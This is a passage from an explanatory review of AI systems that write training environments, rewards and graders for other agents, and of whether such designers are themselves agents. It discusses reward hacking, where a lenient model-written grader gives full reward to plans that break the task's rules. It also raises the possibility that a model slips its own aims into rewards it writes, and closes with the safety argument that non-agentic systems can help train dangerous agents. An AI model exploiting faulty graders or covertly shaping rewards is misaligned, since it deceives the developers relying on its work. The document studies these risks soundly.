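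ASKA's developers programmed its rules, but the SIMA Team's third experiment used worlds generated by Genie 3. SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes, for example by looking for a lollipop in a sweet shop, and Gemini scored the attempts. Scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. SIMA 2 had not practised in natural landscapes, but its scores also rose on most tasks there, such as walking to a red mushroom.

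The SIMA Team describes this as a preliminary example of an agent learning inside a general world model, and it is much narrower than the work in ASKA. Most of the tasks involved only navigation, and Gemini's scores were the only measure of progress. The tasks came from prepared sets, so the experiment does not show Gemini inventing tasks inside a generated world. Genie 3 generated both the practice worlds and the test worlds, so it is unclear whether the practice would help in other environments.

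Google DeepMind announced Genie 4, a successor to Genie 3, on 27 October 2026. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes real-time worlds with sound, more advanced physics and natural human movement. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*, a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes. That is still short for most tasks. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* notes that objects can change or vanish, and warns that an AI trained on inaccurate physics may become good at problems that exist only in the simulation. Google DeepMind lists training robots and agents as one use of Genie 4, but apparently has not yet reported training a policy in it. In November 2026, its *Genie 4* page still linked to SIMA 2 as the company's agent for virtual worlds.

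### A robot arm trained on predicted video

A world model for robot control has to respond correctly to precise movements of an arm. Tang, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained two video models for this purpose in *RoboScape-R*. The first predicts the next camera image from the robot's action. The second takes a written instruction and the opening image, and generates a video of the arm completing the task. The frame in which it predicts that the task is finished becomes the goal image.

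All tasks use the same two-part reward. One part measures how closely the current image resembles the goal image, so the policy gets some reward for partial progress. The other part is 1 when the first model predicts that the task is complete.

The researchers recorded more than 300,000 movements across 80 scenes in ManiSkill, a conventional robot simulator, and trained both models on the recordings from 80% of the scenes. Half of the recordings contained detours and disturbances, because a policy makes odd movements early in training and the model must handle those too. The policies first imitated recorded movements, then practised with PPO, either in ManiSkill with a hand-written reward or in the world model. The table gives their average success rates, in per cent, over four tasks: picking up and placing an object, pushing it, pulling it, and moving it to a target. OpenVLA is a large policy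 that accepts images and text.

| Policy and test | Imitation only | Practice in ManiSkill | Practice in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, familiar scene | 47.5 | 83.8 | 84.7 |
| OpenVLA, familiar scene | 64.5 | 93.0 | 95.0 |
| Small network, new scenes | 9.4 | 26.5 | 71.2 |
| OpenVLA, new scenes | 42.1 | 57.2 | 87.4 |

In familiar scenes, policies trained in predicted video did as well as those trained in ManiSkill, the simulator that the video models had learned from. In new scenes they did much better, which Tang and colleagues attribute to their having practised in several scenes, while the ManiSkill policies practised in only one. But ManiSkill could have supplied more scenes too, since it generated all those in the training data. The results therefore show that a learned model can stand in for a simulator, but not that it trains policies better.

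Tang and colleagues ran all their tests in the ManiSkill simulator, not on a real robot. Their world model is stable for only about 300 frames (12 seconds at its training data's 25 frames a second), which is too short for tasks such as folding clothes.

### Good pictures and useful predictions

A video model can produce realistic video and still predict the results of actions poorly. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested video models as planning aids. An agent proposed several plans, the video model generated the likely result of each, and the agent carried out the plan that looked best. The experiments did not train the agent's policy, so they provide only indirect evidence about training.

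In one task, the agent had to move around a building to identify a partly hidden object. It succeeded 50.3% of the time without a world model and 58.3% with Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters. With SVD, a much smaller generator, it succeeded 61.0% of the time after SVD was trained further on recordings that paired actions with the resulting images. Across models, success rose with controllability, meaning how closely the predicted images matched the actions' real results. Visual quality predicted success less reliably, although the highest success rate, 64.8%, came with Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that did not have the extra training.

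The video models helped least on tasks that depended on contact and exact motion. On robot-arm tasks, an agent run by a vision-language model succeeded 44.5% of the time without a video model and 46.5% with the best one, or four more episodes out of 200. A weaker arm policy improved much more, from 24.0% to 44.7%. Zhang and colleagues also found that in unfamiliar settings, generators produced plausible videos of something other than the requested action. A policy trained on such videos would learn the wrong consequences for its actions, even if the images looked realistic.

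Text simulators can also help agents plan. Li and colleagues let agents in WebShop simulate a purchase before making it, and keep shopping if the simulator predicted failure. With up to ten such checks, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 29.4% and GPT-5's from 51.0% to 53.3%.

### A predictor with no task of its own

World models matter to the dispute about agency because they only need to predict. Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that Genie 3 "is not aware of the agent's goal" and simulates the future based on the agent's actions. SIMA 2 still became better at finding things by practising in Genie 3's simulations.

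The goal has to come from somewhere else, but not necessarily from another agent. In RoboScape-R, a person writes an instruction, one model predicts what the finished task will look like, and a formula compares two images. PPO then adjusts the policy, which is the only part of the system that chooses actions to reach the result.

The RoboScape-R models, however, learned from recordings of purposeful behaviour, produced by a motion-planning program. The policies had also imitated such recordings before practising, just as SIMA 2 had learned from human players. In these cases, the world model improved a policy that could already act to some extent.

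Ha and Schmidhuber's older experiment is a purer case because the policy started with no skill and neither the world model nor its training data contained a goal. The model learned from recordings of random play. The policy learned to dodge fireballs entirely inside the model and could then dodge them in the real game. The task was simple, and the researchers chose survival time as the reward.

SIMA 2's task setter is less clearly a pure predictor, since Gemini can choose tasks according to what the policy needs to learn. Gemini does not need the skills it helps teach. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Pro completed only 7.0% of the tasks in SIMA 2's training games. Genie 4 is even less clearly a pure predictor because, as The Indian Express reports, a Gemini model plans steps and checks frames while the world model generates the scene.

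## Model-written tasks and graders for training language agents

A language agent is a language model trained to act through tools, computers or websites. Training one requires an environment that responds to its actions, such as a mailbox, a code repository or an order system. Developers now use language models to build many of these environments, and have trained models in them that anyone can download.

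### What the environment contains

An environment for a language agent has a starting state, a set of tools, an instruction and a grader. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives an example in which the policy plans a three-day trip from Hangzhou. The starting state is a database of cities, hotels, restaurants and attractions. The tools are functions that query the database, plus one that submits the finished plan. The instruction is a customer's request for a plan in which nothing repeats and the limits on the second day's spending depend on the price of that night's hotel. The grader is a Python function that checks the plan.

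The policy acts by writing text. When the text calls a tool, the environment returns the result for the policy to read before it continues.

In the robot experiments, designers could use a separate fitness function to catch a bad reward. For language agents, the grader's output is usually the reward, so a mistake in the grader directly affects training.

For programming tasks, the grader is often a set of hidden tests that the agent's code must pass. For office tasks, it can check the final state, such as whether the right customer received a refund. *EnvScaler* (2026) argues for checking the state because comparing the agent's tool calls with a reference list, as some earlier systems did, penalises an agent that reaches the same result another way. If no short program can recognise a good answer, a language model can grade answers against a written rubric.

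On a desktop computer, much of the starting state consists of files. In an example from the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), a request requires a table of orders and a table of shipments, but only the orders table exists, so a language model writes a shipment table with matching order numbers. If the model changes any file, it must inspect the materials again before the environment is final.

### How a model writes one

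To make environments like the trip planner, DeepSeek gives a coding agent a task category and an isolated computer with a command line and a search tool. The agent then works through these steps:

1. It finds or invents the data and stores them in a database.
2. It writes the tools.
3. It proposes a simple task, along with a program that solves it and a grader.
4. It runs the solution through the grader. If the grader rejects the solution, the agent rewrites one or the other until they agree.
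5. It makes the task harder and updates the solution and grader, adding tools if the existing ones no longer suffice.

The solution program can use the tools but can't read the database directly, which ensures that a policy with the same tools could solve the task. DeepSeek aims for tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding a trip that satisfies every condition requires searching through many combinations, while checking a given trip takes a few comparisons.

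As a last filter, DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks. The filter removes impossible tasks and graders that reject everything, but it can keep very hard tasks. A task the model solves 1% of the time has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of being kept.

### A grader that accepts a bad plan

These checks are much worse at catching a grader that is too lenient. In the trip-planning task, if the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, both restaurants that day must be rated at least 4.0. A model-written grader would be too lenient if it accepted the plan when only one of the restaurants had that rating.

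The model's own solution picks restaurants rated 4.5 and 4.2. The grader accepts it, as a correct grader would, so the environment passes the test. During training, the policy submits a plan with an expensive hotel and restaurants rated 4.6 and 3.1. This plan breaks the customer's rule but earns the full reward.

The mistake also makes the wrong behaviour easier to find. If one restaurant in five has a rating of 4.0 or more, both restaurants in a random pair meet the threshold 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, as the real rule requires. At least one meets it 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% of the time, which is enough for the faulty rule, so eight in nine of the random pairs that the grader accepts are wrong. The 100-attempt filter doesn't help, because a lenient grader makes a task more likely to pass it.

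The designer has to test the grader on plans known to be wrong to check that it rejects them. The instruction may still be unclear. DeepSeek's published request sets one rule for hotels costing 500 to 800 yuan and a looser one for hotels costing 200 to 500, so both rules apply to a hotel costing exactly 500 yuan.

A grader can also fail correct work. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes how this happens when a designer adds tools at random to make an environment more complex. A new tool may rely on database records that don't exist, so a valid sequence of calls produces an error and training penalises the policy for it. The LongCat developers therefore add a tool only when everything it depends on is already in place. They also check each rubric repeatedly to make sure it accepts any valid solution and rejects incomplete ones.

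### Adjusting the environment between rounds

In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open language model with four billion parameters, redesign its own training environment. In that environment, the model had to write out paths for several characters on a grid so that each reached its goal without falling into a hole or colliding with another. The model answers each puzzle in one go, without tools, but the task allows a controlled test of how well it designs environments.

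People wrote the program that generates the puzzles. For each of eight grid sizes, from 3×3 to 10×10, the model chose that size's share of the 4,000 training puzzles, the density of holes, and the share of puzzles in which a character has to wait for another to pass. It could not change the reward or the test puzzles. The settings for the first round were random. After each round of training, the model received counts of its failures by type and grid size, a record of earlier settings, and some general advice, then chose the settings for the next round.

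Training used only puzzles with two characters, while the test puzzles had three, four or five. The table shows the percentage of answers in which every path was valid.

| Model and training | 3 characters | 4 characters | 5 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no training on the puzzles | 14.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Trained with fixed random settings | 40.4 | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| Settings chosen by the original Qwen3-4B | 45.2 | 27.6 | 16.0 |
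| Settings chosen by the model in training | 51.7 | 33.1 | 18.7 |
| Same, with full details of the learning algorithm in the prompt | 38.8 | 24.8 | 14.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5, no training on the puzzles | 46.2 | 27.0 | 13.5 |

Training on puzzles, even without redesigning the environment, produced most of the improvement over the original, untrained model. Redesigning the environment added another 3.6 to 11.3 percentage points. The model in training chose better settings than the original model, which Chen and colleagues interpret as evidence that it could better identify its own weaknesses. In the first redesign, the original model put all the puzzles on grids of 6×6 or smaller. The model in training kept all eight sizes but put only 5% of the puzzles on the largest, where it was failing too often to learn much.

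The gains depended heavily on the prompt's contents. When the prompt fully described the learning algorithm, the redesigned environments did worse than random settings. Chen and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt and chose the best using the same test puzzles they used for the final scores, so the 51.7% is probably somewhat too high. They also did not compare their results with settings tuned by a person. They describe their model as a better environment designer than GPT and Gemini, but the scores for those models come from solving the puzzles, not from designing training environments.

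One of the six prompts included the model's own summary of why it had chosen the previous settings. That prompt ranked fifth because the model tended to follow its earlier explanation even when it conflicted with the failure counts.

### A counting task built on request

Writing the environment's code is a larger job than choosing its settings. In an NVIDIA tutorial, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using GPT-5.5, wrote an environment that teaches a model to count stars of different colours on canvases of different sizes. A person described the task and pointed Codex to an existing environment about clicking on circles. Codex wrote a program that draws the images. Because the program places the stars, the correct count for each image is known, which makes grading easy.

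The person then gave Codex five hours to train Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a small model that accepts images. Codex measured the model's initial accuracy, ran experiments and adjusted the training. Accuracy rose from 25.0% to 96.9%.

The example shows that one coding agent can write an environment and run the training in it, with a person supplying the goal, the method and the time limit. NVIDIA's staff had also written instructions for Codex on how to run experiments, keep records and use the rented computer. The prompt told Codex to use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce correct answers, so the result provides little evidence about learning by trial and error. It also covers only one task, with images that a program can produce in unlimited numbers. A model can become very good at counting drawn stars without getting better at counting cars in a photograph.

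### Environments by the thousand

DeepSeek-V3.2 is the clearest case of a widely used model trained partly in environments that a model wrote. Its developers list four groups of reinforcement-learning tasks.

| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | real search tools | written by models |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | real code repositories | taken from the internet |
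| Solving problems with code | 5,908 | real code notebook | taken from the internet |
| General tool use | 4,417 | written by models | written by models |

Models wrote both the environment and the instruction for only 5% of the 85,267 tasks. The share is 64% if model-written questions about the real web are included. A model also helped prepare the software tasks by installing each repository's dependencies and getting its tests to run. An automatic check then confirmed that the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests.

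DeepSeek trained an earlier version of the model on the fully synthetic tasks alone to find out whether they teach anything general. Its scores rose substantially on τ²-bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, three outside tests of tool use. A model trained by reinforcement learning only on search and programming did not improve on these tests. The synthetic tasks therefore seem to have taught skills that the larger sets of search and programming tasks did not. DeepSeek did not compare the synthetic tasks with tool-use tasks written by people, so their relative quality is unknown.

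The tasks were also difficult. On a sample of 50, GPT-5 succeeded on its first attempt 62% of the time, while the DeepSeek model that wrote them did so only 12% of the time. A model can evidently write tasks that it usually fails, because it uses the database to build each task and its solution together.

Smaller studies report gains on outside tests too. *EnvFactory* (2026) used 85 environments in seven domains to produce 2,575 examples for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Qwen3 models improved by up to 15% on BFCLv3, a test of tool calls, and by up to 8.6% on MCP-Atlas. *Agent World Model* (2026) used 1,000 environments with 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks, and each task had code to check its result. Agents trained in these environments also did better in ones they had not seen.

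Other developers have built even larger collections:

- The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000 programming tasks, some of them made by inserting bugs into working code. The developers filter out graders that don't work, and trained a separate model to build better environments.
- For LongCat, a model with 560 billion parameters, an automated pipeline wrote more than 60 tools for each of over 20 domains. More than 95% of the designs became working code. Training ran up to 32,000 environments at once, though these need not all have been different.
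- *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on a model from NVIDIA, reports 279,116 simulated customer-service conversations in 838 domains, up from 15,588 in five domains for an earlier model. Language models wrote the company policies and the tools and played the customer, the agent and the environment. Another language model judged the results.

NVIDIA trained a model to imitate the Nemotron conversations rather than to learn by trial and error. It generated 16 conversations for each scenario and dropped the scenario if all succeeded or all failed. The same principle applies in the game curricula, where the policy learns little from levels it always or never solves.

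It is hard to tell from these reports how much the synthetic environments contributed to the finished models, because each model also trained on other data. DeepSeek's separate experiment is more informative, but the report shows the gains only as curves on a chart and gives no estimate of how often the graders are wrong. Comparable counts for the leading closed models do not seem to be public.

### The market for human-built environments

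AI companies also continue to pay people for this work. In February 2026, Scale AI, which supplies training data to Google DeepMind and Meta among others, said that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). An article in The Atlantic, summarised by the radio station WOWO, describes companies hiring former lawyers, investment bankers and management consultants to recreate their old jobs as training environments. One environment is a wrongful-death lawsuit against an assisted-living facility, with more than 100 invented documents.

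Cirrus Sleep is a fictional pillow company built by the data company Turing. According to *Introducing CEO Bench* (Weichsel, 2026), experts wrote more than 500 tasks for it and more than 1,100 files, which cover a year of accounts, contracts, payroll and internal messages. Some of the company's figures conflict by design, because real companies' figures do, and the agent has to work out which to trust. A short program can check whether a trip stays within budget, but not whether an analyst was right to rely on one sales figure over another. This may be why experts still write tasks like these, while DeepSeek's coding agent writes tasks that are easy to check.

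In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained five copies of an NVIDIA model, each on a different set of expert-built tasks. They work for Surge AI, which sells such data. They tested the copies on 12 main benchmarks, eight of which came from other groups, and scores rose by 4.5 to 13.8 percentage points. On AutomationBench, a test of office work with software tools, the copy trained on tool use improved from 14.8% to 27.5%.

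The gains did not carry over to every test. The copy trained on programming did no better on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test (72.8%, against 73.3% before training). The copy trained on questions about documents gained eight points on AutomationBench, but broke at least one of the task's rules in 40.0% of tasks, up from 34.7%. Mehta and Chen did not train a copy on model-written tasks, so their results cannot show whether the experts' work was worth the extra cost.

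Human-built environments also rely on language models. GPT-6.1 Sol graded four of Surge's five training sets, using rubrics or answers that experts had written. AI models that audited the rubrics of one of Surge's own benchmarks judged 49 criteria to be broken. At Turing, several language models look for faults in every task before release, and human experts settle disputes. Weichsel reports that the models sometimes flag a fault only because they cannot take in all the material at once, and that the experts' reference answers occasionally fail the experts' own rubrics.

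## Whether a system that writes training is itself an agent

The designers described so far range from a model that answers one prompt to coding agents that work for hours. Whether any of them is an agent depends on the definition, and *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic AI systems, notes that "AI agent" has no widely accepted one. The same designer can count as an agent under one definition in use but not under another.

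### Agency by degrees

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They list four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

- underspecification: the system can achieve a goal without detailed instructions on how to do it;
- directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a person in between;
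- goal-directedness: it acts as if it had been designed or trained to achieve a measurable objective;
- long-term planning: it makes a series of decisions that depend on one another, or predicts far ahead.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user has to type queries, read papers and take notes, while a more agentic system needs only the topic.

When a model writes reward code in a single call, its task is quite underspecified, since it gets a sentence about the task and has to work out what to reward. It plans little, because its part ends with the reply. How direct its impact is depends on other people's choices. The same code has an indirect impact if an engineer reads it before using it, and a direct impact if a script starts training at once.

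Eureka's search loop has these properties to a greater degree. It runs for most of a day without human help, and each round builds on the previous one. But Chan and colleagues do not consider running unattended enough to make a system an agent. They describe many factory robots as autonomous but not agents, because the robots affect only the product they are making. A coding agent that plans its own experiments has the most agency of the three designers on this scale.

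### Acting differently in a different world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block it is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. Ice makes it slip in the wrong direction a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. A mouse that heads right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it heads left. If the ice made it slip three quarters of the time, heading left would be better. If the mouse learned of this change and switched direction, that would show it had been heading right to get the cheese.

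A thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, but the finished policy generally is not, because it no longer changes. If "toggle" stopped opening doors, the trained key-and-door robot would keep toggling until someone retrained it.

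A single model call is harder to classify. Suppose the learning algorithm minimised the reward instead of maximising it. Unless the prompt mentioned this change, the model would write the same code and the policy would learn to avoid the goal. If informed, the model would presumably reverse the signs of the rewards. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because they usually adapt when informed of such changes, and a language model can be informed of them too.

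Their formal procedure also checks whether a system stops responding to changes in a result once its actions cannot affect that result, as it should if it acts for the sake of the result. An experimenter could ask a model for a reward that makes a humanoid run backwards, and add that a script will delete the code unread. A designer that cared only about how the robot moves would have no reason to fit the code to the request. A model that just answers questions would write the backwards reward anyway, which would suggest that it does not choose its outputs for their effects. Nobody seems to have tried this on a model that writes rewards. The result could also be misleading, since the model might not treat the claim about deletion as true.

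The search loop passes the basic test more easily. If the algorithm minimised rewards, policies trained on ordinary rewards would get very poor fitness scores. The script would keep whichever candidate did best under the new conditions, and GPT-4 would revise it. The loop can therefore adapt without anyone telling the model what has changed, as long as at least one candidate is good enough to build on.

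### Where the comparing happens

Agency can also mean comparing possible outcomes while deciding what to do. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two things people call optimisation. A selection process tries many options, gets feedback on each and outputs the best, so a bad attempt only wastes time. A control process has only one run, so every action affects the result. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has to steer by its sensors and cannot go back to try another path.

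Search and control are often combined. A chess program is a controller because it cannot take back a move, but it chooses each move by searching through many possibilities. Search is also a common way to design controllers, as in reinforcement learning in a simulator. PPO improves a policy over thousands of practice episodes, and the finished policy must control a robot that may get only one attempt.

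Beren Millidge draws a related distinction in Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. Direct optimisation works out a response when a new situation arises, for instance by searching through possible moves. Amortised optimisation learns a mapping from situations to good responses in advance. Learning the mapping takes a lot of computation, but it can then be applied many times with little more. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computing power, while one that relies on a learned mapping would have to be trained on millions of games.

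A policy trained with PPO is amortised, because better and worse actions were compared during training and the policy now produces an action without searching. Language models are mostly amortised too, but Millidge regards chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, as a very basic form of direct optimisation. A model could also search inside a single pass through its network. Millidge thinks, but is not sure, that this is difficult with current designs because each pass has a fixed number of steps.

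When a model returns reward code in one call, it may write out several ideas, predict how a robot would exploit each, and choose one, but it compares only predicted outcomes because it has no training results. In Eureka, a script compares the training results, and GPT-4 receives figures for the winning reward but not for the other 15. RF-Agent's tree search belongs to a family of methods that Millidge gives as the classic example of direct optimisation. A script runs that search too, although the language model estimates how promising each reward is.

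| Designer | Compared in the model | Compared in the outer loop | Compared in policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | at most, predicted results of different rewards | nothing | returns from different actions |
| Search loop | the same, with figures from the last winner | fitness of all the trained policies | returns from different actions |
| Coding agent | results of its own experiments | success rates, measured by a program | returns from different actions, if it uses reinforcement learning |

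Where the optimisation happens matters for safety. According to Millidge, an amortised system's behaviour in new situations tends to stay close to what it learned, while a direct optimiser with enough computing power can depart from its past behaviour without limit. If so, a model's earlier answers are a fair guide to the reward it will write in one call, but a poorer guide to what a search over 400 rewards will find.

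### What counts as the system

The verdicts above depend on what we count as part of the system. The candidate agent could be GPT-4 alone, GPT-4 with Eureka's script, or both with the learning algorithm. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence is unavoidable, because anyone judging whether something is an agent must choose where it ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and what counts as adapting.

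Goals are particularly hard to attribute because any behaviour fits some goal. One could describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as wanting 20 degrees. In reinforcement learning, every behaviour is optimal if the reward is always zero. An observer therefore needs some further principle, such as whether attributing goals to the system helps to predict it. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave the formal proof to later work.

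Their argument still allows some answers to be better than others, depending on the question. Someone who asks whether GPT-4 might slip its own aims into a reward needs to draw the boundary around the model. The boundary has to include the script and the training if the question is what will happen when a company runs the whole system overnight. By Kenton and colleagues' test, that larger system is an agent whether or not the model is one.

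### Coding agents in charge of robots

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest case of an agentic designer. Its coding agents ran experiments on real robots. The team, from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley, built eight stations, each with two robot arms, a computer and a coding agent. The tasks were pushing a T-shaped block into position (Push-T), inserting pins into 4 mm holes, seating a graphics processor in a motherboard, and cutting a zip tie.

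People helped build the environment by describing the task, recording a few minutes of successful and failed attempts, and specifying how accurate and fast the success check had to be. They also restricted where and how the arms could move, and an attempt failed if the robot broke these limits. The coding agents wrote the routines for resetting the scene and the success checks, which served as rewards, then revised them in response to human feedback.

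For pin insertion, an agent's check combined camera images, insertion depth and force. For zip ties, the check used two camera views, because in a single view a loose strap could look as if it had gone through the head. The agent could study its errors on a set of labelled examples, but it could not train on them or change how the test was scored.

After that, the environment was fixed and the agents worked without human help. For pin insertion, they had to succeed 50 times in a row. Their instructions were to study reinforcement learning, imitation and combinations of the two, and to share their work through Git, a version-control system. They had internet access and could run commands without approval. They read research papers, formed hypotheses, rewrote the training code and decided which of the other agents' changes to adopt. The largest gain that Xiao and colleagues highlight on pin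 insertion, 10.8 percentage points, came from adding a term that kept the policy close to recorded behaviour. A change to the batch size added 0.9 points.

The agents developed policies with success rates of up to 99% on Push-T, pin insertion and zip-tie cutting. This figure allows for eight retries per attempt, so it is not the success rate of a single try. If tries were independent, a robot that succeeded on 44% of them would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries (1 − 0.56⁸). The tries are not independent, since the robot can respond to a failure. Xiao and colleagues argue that recovering from mistakes is part of the skill.

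Going from one agent and one robot to eight of each cut the time needed for Push-T from about five hours to two, and for pin insertion from more than 90 minutes to about 40. Total robot time on Push-T rose from about 5 hours to 16. The agents in the larger team spent more time summarising each other's work, so each robot was idle more, and the amount of text the agents processed grew faster than the size of the team.

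Real robots were also much harder than simulated ones. Xiao and colleagues tested three coding agents on Push-T: Codex (running GPT-5.5), Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code (Kimi K2.6). All three solved it in simulation. Codex and Claude Code reached 95% success in about two hours, and Kimi Code took twice as long. Two of the three failed on the real robot, where friction and the movement of objects varied from trial to trial. In this comparison the agents wrote control programs and did not train neural networks, so it tests how well they run experiments more than how well they design rewards.

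ENPIRE's agents show that a designer can meet all the definitions above while working towards a goal that someone else has set. They made long chains of decisions with direct effects on physical objects, changed their methods when results changed, and compared outcomes themselves. Because robot time was scarce, they also had to choose carefully what to try next. Demski points out that an efficient search involves control in this sense, since every evaluation uses resources. But the agents' goal came from a prompt, and they could not alter the success check once they were being scored by it.

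### Removing or replacing the model

The model's agency contributes nothing further to training once the reward is written, if training would go on exactly as before with the model deleted. It would, because the simulator needs only the code. Deleting the model from Dreaming in Code would stop the supply of new levels, and deleting ENPIRE's agents would end the research, though the policies they had already trained would still work. So a policy can learn to act towards a goal without an agent guiding it at the time. This does not prove that no agent was needed earlier, since people can also follow written instructions after their author has died.

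Another test is to replace the model with random mutation, which researchers were using to write reward functions long before language models could write code. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) used genetic programming, which randomly changes a population of programs and keeps the fitter ones. Each program was a reward function for the hungry and thirsty creature that Singh and colleagues had studied, and the creature trained with it in a range of layouts.

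The evolved rewards led to higher fitness than rewarding the creature directly for being fed, and also higher than the best reward Singh and colleagues had found by trying a fixed set of values. When Niekum added two or four irrelevant random numbers to the inputs, the search slowed only a little, apparently because evolution favored rewards that didn't use them.

*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) suggests that such searches are most useful when the environment varies or changes, or when the learner has little time. A note in W. Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming describes the gain in an unchanging environment as statistically significant but apparently slight.

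Random mutation has no understanding of food or water, and nobody would call it an agent. Yet when a fitness function selected among the rewards it produced, the process found ones that taught a creature to look after itself. The creature lived in a 6×6 grid, where training takes little compute. For a humanoid or a robotic hand, random changes would presumably need far more attempts than Eureka's 400, and most would be wasted. A language model makes better guesses, which saves training runs, but the loop can work without a designer that is an agent.

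If a person, who is certainly an agent, had typed the same code that GPT-4 wrote, PPO would have trained the same policy, apart from random variation. The learning algorithm receives only the reward values, not the author's intentions. Being an agent also doesn't make someone good at writing rewards. Most of the people in Booth and colleagues' experiment, which used the same creature, got the reward wrong.

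A person who sees a robot flailing can decide that the fitness function is wrong or abandon the project, which the code alone does not show. Eureka gives GPT-4 no opportunity to do either. ENPIRE's agents could watch videos of their robots, but the success check was fixed.

### Designers that were trained to act

These thought experiments concern what a designer needs in principle. The actual experiments are weaker evidence about non-agentic designers, because reinforcement learning shaped most of the language models in them. OpenAI used it to train GPT-4 to give answers that people preferred. Developers have since used it to train models to use tools and complete long tasks, as the last section described. When Opus 5 writes a good reward in one call, its role is non-agentic, but some of its skill may come from being trained as an agent.

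The newest models can also control robots in place of a trained policy. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Agentic Robots* that GPT-6 Astra, with no training for the tasks, controlled simulated robots with an average success rate of 22.5% on 42 tasks. The best specially trained robot policy they list for comparison reached 19.3%.

The confound could work in two ways. Practice at acting may teach a model which rewards lead to which behaviour, so a model without that practice would be a worse designer. Or the practice may give the model aims that affect what it writes. Kenton and colleagues note that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. If the same is true of language models, limiting one to a single answer restricts what it can do but does not remove the goal-directedness it gained in training.

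A cleaner test would use a base model, one trained only to predict text and not yet tuned by reinforcement learning. No published experiment appears to have had such a model write reward code for a policy. The nearest case is ELLM, the system presented in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023). It used Codex, an early OpenAI model trained to continue program code, not the company's later coding agent of the same name.

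Codex chose goals for a policy in the game Crafter. At each step, a script gave it a description of the scene, a list of verbs and the question "What do you do?", and Codex continued the text with suggestions such as chopping a tree. A separate program turned the policy's latest action into words and compared them with the suggestions. The reward was

r = max_i cos(E(c), E(g_i)) if this exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

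Here c is the description of what the policy just did, g_i is one of the suggested goals, and E turns a text into a list of numbers. The cosine (cos) is near 1 when two texts have similar meanings. The script dropped any goal the policy had already achieved in that episode, so the policy could not keep earning the same reward.

About 65% of the suggestions were sensible and achievable in the situation. Another 5% were impossible under the game's rules, such as building a house, and the rest did not fit the scene or made no sense. Policies trained on these rewards still learned a wider range of useful behaviour than policies rewarded for novelty, and they usually did as well or better when later trained on specific tasks.

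This shows that a model trained to predict text can supply goals that a policy then learns to pursue. But Du and colleagues, not Codex, wrote the reward function. They also supplied the verbs and the descriptions, and made the game slightly easier. Codex had learned from text by people with goals, and the question prompted it to continue as a player would. Being a predictor does not rule out agency, though. Chan and colleagues point out that some training procedures can lead even a simple predictor to influence the world, for example by changing users' interests instead of predicting them better.

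Researchers could run the missing experiment now, because developers have released both the base and tuned versions of some open models, including several sizes of Qwen3. They could put both versions into the same search loop with the same number of training runs. If the base model did about as well, that would be good evidence that reward design does not depend on training to act. If it did worse, the cause would be less clear, because tuning also teaches a model to follow instructions, and a base model might fail by continuing the prompt with something other than a program.

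## The argument that non-agentic AI can produce agents

Some AI safety researchers want to build powerful systems that only answer questions. A system that pursues no outcomes would have no reason of its own to deceive people or resist a shutdown. But people can act on its answers, and one way to act on them is to train an agent. This worry rests on four premises:

1. A system that pursues no outcomes can write rewards, tasks and simulated worlds.
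2. With known learning algorithms and enough computing power, those designs are sufficient to train capable agents.
3. Someone will run the training.
4. The designer's lack of goals does not limit the goals of the agents that result.

The conclusion is that keeping a system non-agentic does not by itself prevent it from helping to produce dangerous agents.

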